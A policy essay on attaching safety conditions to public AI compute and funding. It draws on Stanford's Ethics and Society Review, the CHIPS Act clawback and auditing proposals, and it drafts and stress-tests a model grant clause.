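Private evaluators, many of them small non-profit organisations, have much of the practical skill. The developer usually sets their terms, including how long they have, which version they see and what they may publish. An evaluator that published an embarrassing result might not be invited back. Accreditation could help if an independent body checked evaluators' competence and conflicts of interest and could withdraw its approval. That body would need agreed standards, which exist for cybersecurity assessors, but testers of dangerous AI capabilities still disagree about which tests are good enough.

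State laws may also create demand for outside checks. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used third-party evaluators, but it does not require an audit. The auditor laws of Illinois and California could bring more people into auditing. The value of these laws will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether the auditor can examine models and systems or only the company's paperwork. The same questions apply to the outside auditors promised in the White House Accord.

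Different statements need different checkers. An accountant could verify the amount of computing power or the date of a test, and a security firm could try to break into a network. Repeating a test for biological weapons requires specialists and secure facilities, so government institutes or evaluators that already have clearance are probably best placed to do it. Employees are often the only people who know about an unreported incident, so SB 53's whistleblower protections may improve incident reporting more than an annual audit would.

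## How a condition could be drafted

Outsiders struggled to check developers' voluntary promises partly because nobody had agreed beforehand what evidence would count. An agency that attaches a condition to public benefits can specify that evidence before anyone signs. Two American funding conditions do this in different ways. Stanford University withholds AI research grants until a panel has discussed each project's risks with the researchers. The US Commerce Department can reclaim semiconductor subsidies from a company that works on sensitive technology with a forbidden partner.

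### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

University review boards protect people who take part in experiments, but under US rules the boards should not consider the long-range effects of the knowledge gained. A project that trains a model on public data may therefore get no ethical review. In 2020 Stanford began requiring an ethical review for grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how the first year went.

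Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal. It lists the risks to society, to particular groups and to other countries, and explains what the team will do about them. HAI judges the proposals on merit and sends those it wants to fund to a review panel. At least two professors, one from the field and one from another discipline, read each proposal and privately score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects. It clears some with written comments and asks the other teams to respond. The panel's chairs handle the responses, because the first comments are anonymous and the reviewers may be the applicants' colleagues. HAI releases the money once the review is complete. The panel can advise against a grant, but HAI makes the final decision.

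Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the designers began to require a specific plan for reducing each risk.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It asked for a response from all six teams seeking large grants and from 10 of the 35 seeking small "seed" grants, and it eventually supported all 41. There is some evidence that the panel improved the projects and some that it was too lenient. A team building AI tutors promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present and to test them with varied groups of pupils. A team developing stress sensors for workplaces could not say how it would stop employers from misusing them. The panel accepted its promise to explain the privacy features in every paper, though employers could still ignore those features. At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects.

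Of the 23 seed-grant leaders who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all would submit to it again. But 37% of those who weren't required to respond to the panel would submit again only if HAI required it. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name something they had changed, and one had rebuilt the project around privacy. Another might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data. Several wanted more guidance on which risks mattered most, and one found the last round "a little bit like busy work".

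The survey has no figures from before the review. Bernstein and colleagues were also evaluating their own programme, although they brought in outsiders for the interviews, and they did not report whether teams later kept their promises. Still, the comments gave researchers something to act on, because in 26 of the 35 seed projects the panel raised a risk that the applicants had missed.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research money, according to Stanford HAI (2024). In one project, which resembled the invented chemistry group's, researchers were building a model to predict whether new chemicals were toxic and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, the team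 concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and voluntarily went back to the panel for help. The panel then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. If the team had only had to fill in a fixed form, its first answer would probably have been enough.

The requirement is still in force. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* asks for a one-page statement with applications for up to $75,000.

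### Repayment under the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises chip factories in the United States. A company that takes the money must not knowingly engage in joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern" if the technology raises national-security concerns. The government calls the penalty for breaking this rule the Technology Clawback.

NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) sets out one such condition. The rule lists the sensitive technologies, so a company can read the list before it signs. A company can protect joint projects already under way by recording them in its funding agreement, although the government may refuse an award if those projects conflict with the Act's goals. If the company breaks the condition, the government may recover up to the full award. The government can also act if a parent, subsidiary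 or sister company does the forbidden work, so a company cannot avoid the condition by moving a project to an affiliate.

Some definitions use numerical thresholds. According to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company counts as controlled by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia if that country's government holds at least 25% of its voting shares, board seats or equity. Other parts of the definition require judgement. Several companies wanted to rely only on official lists of forbidden partners, but the department refused and told them to use "appropriate diligence". Another commenter warned that China could evade any list by creating small, hard-to-track research bodies.

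The department received 27 comments on its draft and made several exceptions. Companies may work with international standards bodies, carry out research within their own corporate group, and service products they have sold. The department refused to exempt fundamental research, because a forbidden partner could benefit from advances on published work. Berkeley Lab's *Final rule on national security guardrails for CHIPS Act funding* notes that the rule does not make clear whether fundamental research is exempt from the licensing ban.

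A related condition limits factory expansion in those countries. The draft counted any transaction worth at least $100,000 as significant, but the department dropped that definition (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). The department then had to revise its definition of "material expansion" within months of the final rule. Even a careful drafter should therefore expect to correct a clause after companies begin to use it.

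The AI Now Institute cites the Technology Clawback as a strong example of enforcement and complains that many of the Act's other conditions were not binding. But the government's descriptions of the penalty differ, since the rule allows recovery of "up to" the full award while NIST's guidance says the government will recover all of it. The guidance adds that the rule takes precedence, but a company that read only one of them could misjudge its risk. No repayment under the Technology Clawback appears to have become public, so there is little evidence of how well it works as a deterrent.

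### A proposal to make evaluation a funding condition

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, propose that funders pay for AI systems only if the systems are independently evaluated. The proposal covers systems used in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, and is aimed mainly at development banks and charities. Evaluation would run from design through use, with more scrutiny for systems that have more power over people. Each system's own budget would cover its evaluation. The contract would guarantee that the results are published, whatever they turn out to be.

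This last requirement comes from experience. In March 2020 Eticas, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, delivered an audit of a Latin American government's model that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The audit found that in practice the model detected poverty. The institution that commissioned the audit never released it. Eticas's audit of a Brazilian hospital system became public because the funder chose to publish it.

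Eticas sells audits, so it would benefit from the proposal. The condition is also untested, since no major funder in these regions appears to impose it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard draw their evidence from other fields. Researchers' compliance with rules on free public access to their papers rose above 80% once funders tied enforcement to grant payments. After medical journals made registration of clinical trials a condition of publication in 2005, registrations tripled within two years. These figures count filings, and universities have shown they can file a certification without changing much. One sign of a deeper effect is that the share of large, publicly funded heart trials reporting a positive result fell from 57% before registration became mandatory to 8% afterwards. This suggests that researchers could no longer choose a flattering result after seeing the data, though other changes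 in medical research may explain part of the fall.

### Choices and their costs

#### What to ask

Answers about acts are easier to check than answers about beliefs, and the questions are less likely to cause resentment. Protesters in Canada lost their main complaint when the government asked how the money would be used, and the oath that worked best in experiments named the exact task. But a list of acts leaves out whatever the drafter did not foresee. A group that tests its model for help with poisons might overlook explosives. Stanford's open-ended statement is better at revealing such risks.

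An agency can use both methods if it keeps them apart. Applicants could discuss risks freely in one part of the form, where no penalty applies, and sign a short list of facts in another, where one does. If penalties apply to both parts, a lawyer will advise applicants to admit as little as possible. Funders have often given applicants little reason to admit risks. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) argues that grant criteria about public benefit encourage applicants to describe only the good effects of their work.

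Congress tried to change this in 2022. Under Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 19052 (Research ethics)*, NSF must have applicants address ethical and societal considerations where these apply. Applicants may describe "readily foreseeable" risks or assert that none is apparent. That assertion is an opinion, so it would be hard to prove false, and a busy applicant might choose it for the same reason that some NeurIPS authors wrote "not applicable". The law required NSF to issue guidance on what "readily foreseeable" means and to change its instructions by August 2024. NSF was still collecting comments on the subject after that deadline, through its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024).

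Definitions take time to write, and people will look for ways around them, as the AFL did with the word "officer". Advance rulings can help with cases the drafter missed. The CHIPS office discusses individual cases with applicants, but an agency could go further and treat its written answers as binding. It would then be hard to argue that a laboratory that followed such an answer had knowingly lied. The agency would need expert staff to answer questions and a deadline for answering them, because a student who graduates in June can't use an answer that arrives in September.

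#### Who signs, and how much

In the invented chemistry case, the research officer signed and the professor, who knew the facts, did not. Both should sign, the professor to attest to the facts of the project and the officer to attest that her office holds the records. Signing puts some professors at personal risk, and a few may refuse for that reason. A student should not have to sign for a supervisor's decisions.

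The length of the form should depend on the hazard. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the EU's previous research programme did this. Applicants filled in a checklist. Staff first checked many of the proposals that raised no obvious issue, outside experts screened the others, and only serious or complex cases got a full assessment. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a first reading by staff could halve the number of proposals professors review.

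For public compute, an agency might use a scale like this one:

| Invented applicant | Who signs | What they attach |
|---|---|---|
| Student with 500 chip-hours and ordinary text data | Student and supervisor | Nothing beyond the usual terms of use |
| University group with 400,000 chip-hours and a chemistry model | Professor and research officer | Stopping procedure and test results |
| Start-up with 5 million chip-hours and a general-purpose model | Chief executive and technical lead | An outside evaluator's report at each stage |

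Hours alone would be a poor measure, because someone can make a finished model more dangerous with very little computing. A student who wanted to use pathogen data should therefore move to the second row. Applicants may also split a large project into small ones to get the shorter form, so the agency should add up the hours of linked projects. AI Now would similarly count all of a parent company's subsidiaries together for data-centre subsidies.

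#### Evidence and staged release

Asking developers for a document can do more than asking whether they have one, as NSF's inspector general found with ethics-training plans. Someone then has to read the documents, since collecting them unread is only slightly better than collecting certifications. An agency short of reviewers could read a random sample in full.

An operator can release computing time in stages, which is harder to do with a building or a one-off payment. If a group receives a quarter of its hours at the start, the operator can check the early work before releasing the rest. Stanford has most of its leverage before it releases the money. In medical research, *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that approval before a study has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers and that review should also happen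 afterwards. Staged release allows a review partway through, while the group still needs more computing time.

Each check can also leave salaried researchers waiting. The operator could promise to release the hours automatically if it misses a deadline, but then an understaffed operator might let a badly run project continue.

#### Penalties, reports and costs

If the only penalty is ruinous, honest applicants with a good alternative may refuse the terms, and officials may hesitate to enforce them. A better clause would require correction of mistakes that the recipient reports promptly, repayment for breaches it hid or ignored, and exclusion for knowingly lying. AI Now would likewise exclude companies that repeatedly break the terms from future support. Under the CHIPS rules, the government can waive repayment for a breach of the limit on factory expansion if the company makes and keeps an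 agreement to reduce the harm, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. The agency cannot waive the False Claims Act in a grant form, but clear wording reduces the chance that an honest mistake ends in court.

Staff started the False Claims Act cases against Penn State and Georgia Tech, so an agency should protect insiders who report problems. US law already forbids reprisals against employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who report wrongdoing. A student without an employment contract may not have this protection, so the clause should explicitly cover students. Reports should go to someone outside the programme office, which may not want to hear that a project it chose has gone wrong. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and investigating them will take time from careful groups.

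The agency should also cover the cost of meeting the condition, because bills like those small defence contractors faced for cybersecurity assessments would keep small AI groups away from public compute. Galdon Clavell and Magaard would include evaluation in the project's budget. If the agency's total budget is fixed, it would then fund fewer projects.

Finally, a condition needs an expiry date and a plan for testing whether it works. Nobody published an evaluation of the software attestation before the White House dropped it. Nishi and colleagues point out that earlier studies of ethics review did not test whether it changed the research. An agency could apply the condition to a randomly chosen half of eligible projects, then to the rest a year later. During that year, it could compare how many groups in each half ran tests, found problems, withdrew their applications or cancelled lawful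 work. This would leave some projects unchecked for a year. The expiry date also carries a risk, since a useful condition might lapse because nobody finished the evaluation.

### Two clauses for the same award

Suppose the agency offers the chemistry group 400,000 chip-hours and $300,000, as before. A vague clause might read: "The recipient is committed to responsible AI, does no dangerous work and will test its models adequately."

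A specific clause is longer:

1. The group will use the hours only for the project in its application, and will not train a model on the datasets listed in Schedule A.
2. The operator will release 100,000 hours at the start. It will release the rest within ten working days of receiving the group's written procedure for stopping a training run, the log of one practice stop, and a signed account of how the group used the first hours. The group will sign another account when the award ends.
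3. Before anyone outside the named project team can use a model trained with these hours, an evaluator paid by the agency will run the chemistry test in Schedule B on that version. The group will not release a version that scores above the danger limit in the schedule. Any further training makes a new version.
4. The professor signs that the group's statements are true, and the research officer signs that her office holds the records.
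5. The clause covers only work that uses these hours. Testing a model for dangerous answers does not breach it.
6. The agency will answer written questions within ten working days and will stand by its answers.
7. An error that the university reports within 30 days of discovery needs only correction. For any other breach, the university repays $2 for each hour affected. If someone knowingly signs a false statement, the university repays the whole award and that person cannot apply for three years.
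8. The university will not punish anyone, including a student, who reports a breach.
9. The clause expires after three years unless the agency publishes an evaluation and renews it.

Nobody has tried either clause, so what follows is a prediction from the earlier cases.

**Refusal.** A professor at the same university studies nerve agents to find antidotes. She objects to the vague clause because she can't honestly sign that the university "does no dangerous work". She could also complain that the government wants her to profess a commitment. Because the vague clause contains no particular duty that the agency could adjust, they would have to argue about the whole sentence. She has nothing to object to in the specific clause, since her laboratory uses none of the computing hours. The chemistry group might still refuse if a company that sponsors it won't let an outsider test the model. The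 agency could offer the company a confidentiality agreement, and if that fails, it could reasonably give the hours to another group.

**Minimal compliance.** A group that wanted to do as little as possible could meet the vague clause by publishing a one-page policy and asking the finished model a single question about poisons. Under the specific clause, it would copy another university's stopping procedure, run one practice stop, leave the test to the evaluator and ignore dangers outside Schedule B. It could also train the model on published test questions to raise its score, so the evaluator should keep some questions secret. Even so, the agency would know the group had stopped a run at least once, and it would have a score for the version that people will use.

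**False signing.** A dishonest professor could sign the vague clause at almost no risk, because the agency could not prove what he considered "adequate". The specific clause leaves him less to lie about, since he does not run the test himself. He could still give 50,000 hours to a sponsor's project, as in the earlier example, and report them falsely. If the university had to repay only the price of those hours, $100,000, he would still find the deal attractive, because the sponsor would save $100,000 for certain and the university would repay it only if somebody noticed. But he also has to sign accounts of how the group used the hours, so a knowing lie would cost the university the whole award, worth $1.1 million. The expected loss then exceeds the gain if the chance of detection is more than one in 11. The operator has logs of every job, so it could achieve that by checking one project in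 five. The professor might be willing to let the university take the loss, so he would also be personally barred from applying.

**Over-compliance.** The vague clause might lead the research officer to cancel the test for toxic agents, and perhaps to question the antidote research too. Under the specific clause, item 5 allows the test, and she can ask the agency about anything else. Some caution would remain, because releasing the model triggers an outside test. The group might never release it, which would deprive other chemists of a useful tool. The agency should count releases when it evaluates the clause.

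The specific clause is more expensive to administer because the agency has to pay an evaluator, keep two schedules up to date and answer questions on time. Using it for the student with 500 hours would be excessive.

### Objections

Neither clause would affect frontier developers, which don't need public compute and could turn down a government contract with similar terms. A funder has much more power when recipients have few alternatives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that dedicated funding for AI in developing countries is only $350 million to $600 million a year and comes mostly from about a dozen institutions. A health ministry that depends on one of them can't easily refuse its conditions, whether they are good or bad. Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore insist that people in the affected regions build and hold the capacity to evaluate, so that funders don't just impose their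 own terms.

Refusal may also result in a less careful applicant getting the benefit, as in the invented case of the two laboratories. Stanford's experience suggests the opposite can happen too. A few researchers applied partly because of the ethics review, though nobody knows how many others stayed away. Clear wording and paid-for tests should reduce the problem. The agency could also let applicants meet the same aim in another way, such as through a different test of equal difficulty, and publish the number of refusals and the reasons for them.

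A government can also keep the form and change the questions to suit its politics. In Stanford's review, the most common concern was bias, which came up in 80% of projects, while worsening inequality came up in 60%. If a federal agency had adopted the same form in 2024, officials who were suspicious of diversity programmes would have inherited it a year later and could have used it to look for research they disliked.

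Bernstein and colleagues leave the decision about what is ethical to a panel of respected professors from across the university. This works only as long as both the people under review and the funders respect those professors. A drafter can make abuse harder by writing the condition's purpose into law, limiting the condition to the funded work, and applying changes only to new awards. But a determined government with a majority in Congress could undo all of these protections, so someone who distrusts future governments could reasonably oppose even a well-drafted condition.

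### A legal duty or a subsidy instead

Congress could instead require every developer above a certain level of risk to run the tests, whether or not it takes public money. This would reach frontier developers, and careful companies would not lose business to rivals that refused. It would also avoid putting the heaviest paperwork on poor university groups. But Congress would have to agree on it, and it raises the same fears as licensing about costs and large companies influencing the rules.

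A legal duty also needs enforcement. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish a yearly bias audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered did so, and all of those reported acceptable results. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their software. A safety law that let developers decide whether their models were risky enough to be covered would have the same weakness. A condition on public compute is easier to enforce because the operator knows who its users are and can withhold their next allocation of computing hours.

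An unconditional subsidy would pay for safety work without requiring anyone to attest to anything else. Nobody would have to refuse the money on principle or give up lawful research to get it, and a government could not easily use it to control what recipients say. The subsidy suits cases where researchers want to run tests but can't afford them. It does little about developers that would rather not know what their models can do, since they need not apply. Applicants could also get the money for ordinary capability research by labeling it as safety work.

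A subsidy would also change the invented director's choice between testing and lying, because she would save nothing by skipping tests the government paid for. The agency could pay the evaluator directly, as the specific clause provides, so that the director couldn't keep the money and skip the tests. It could also offer the service to laboratories that receive no other public money, including frontier developers, if they agreed to let the evaluator in.
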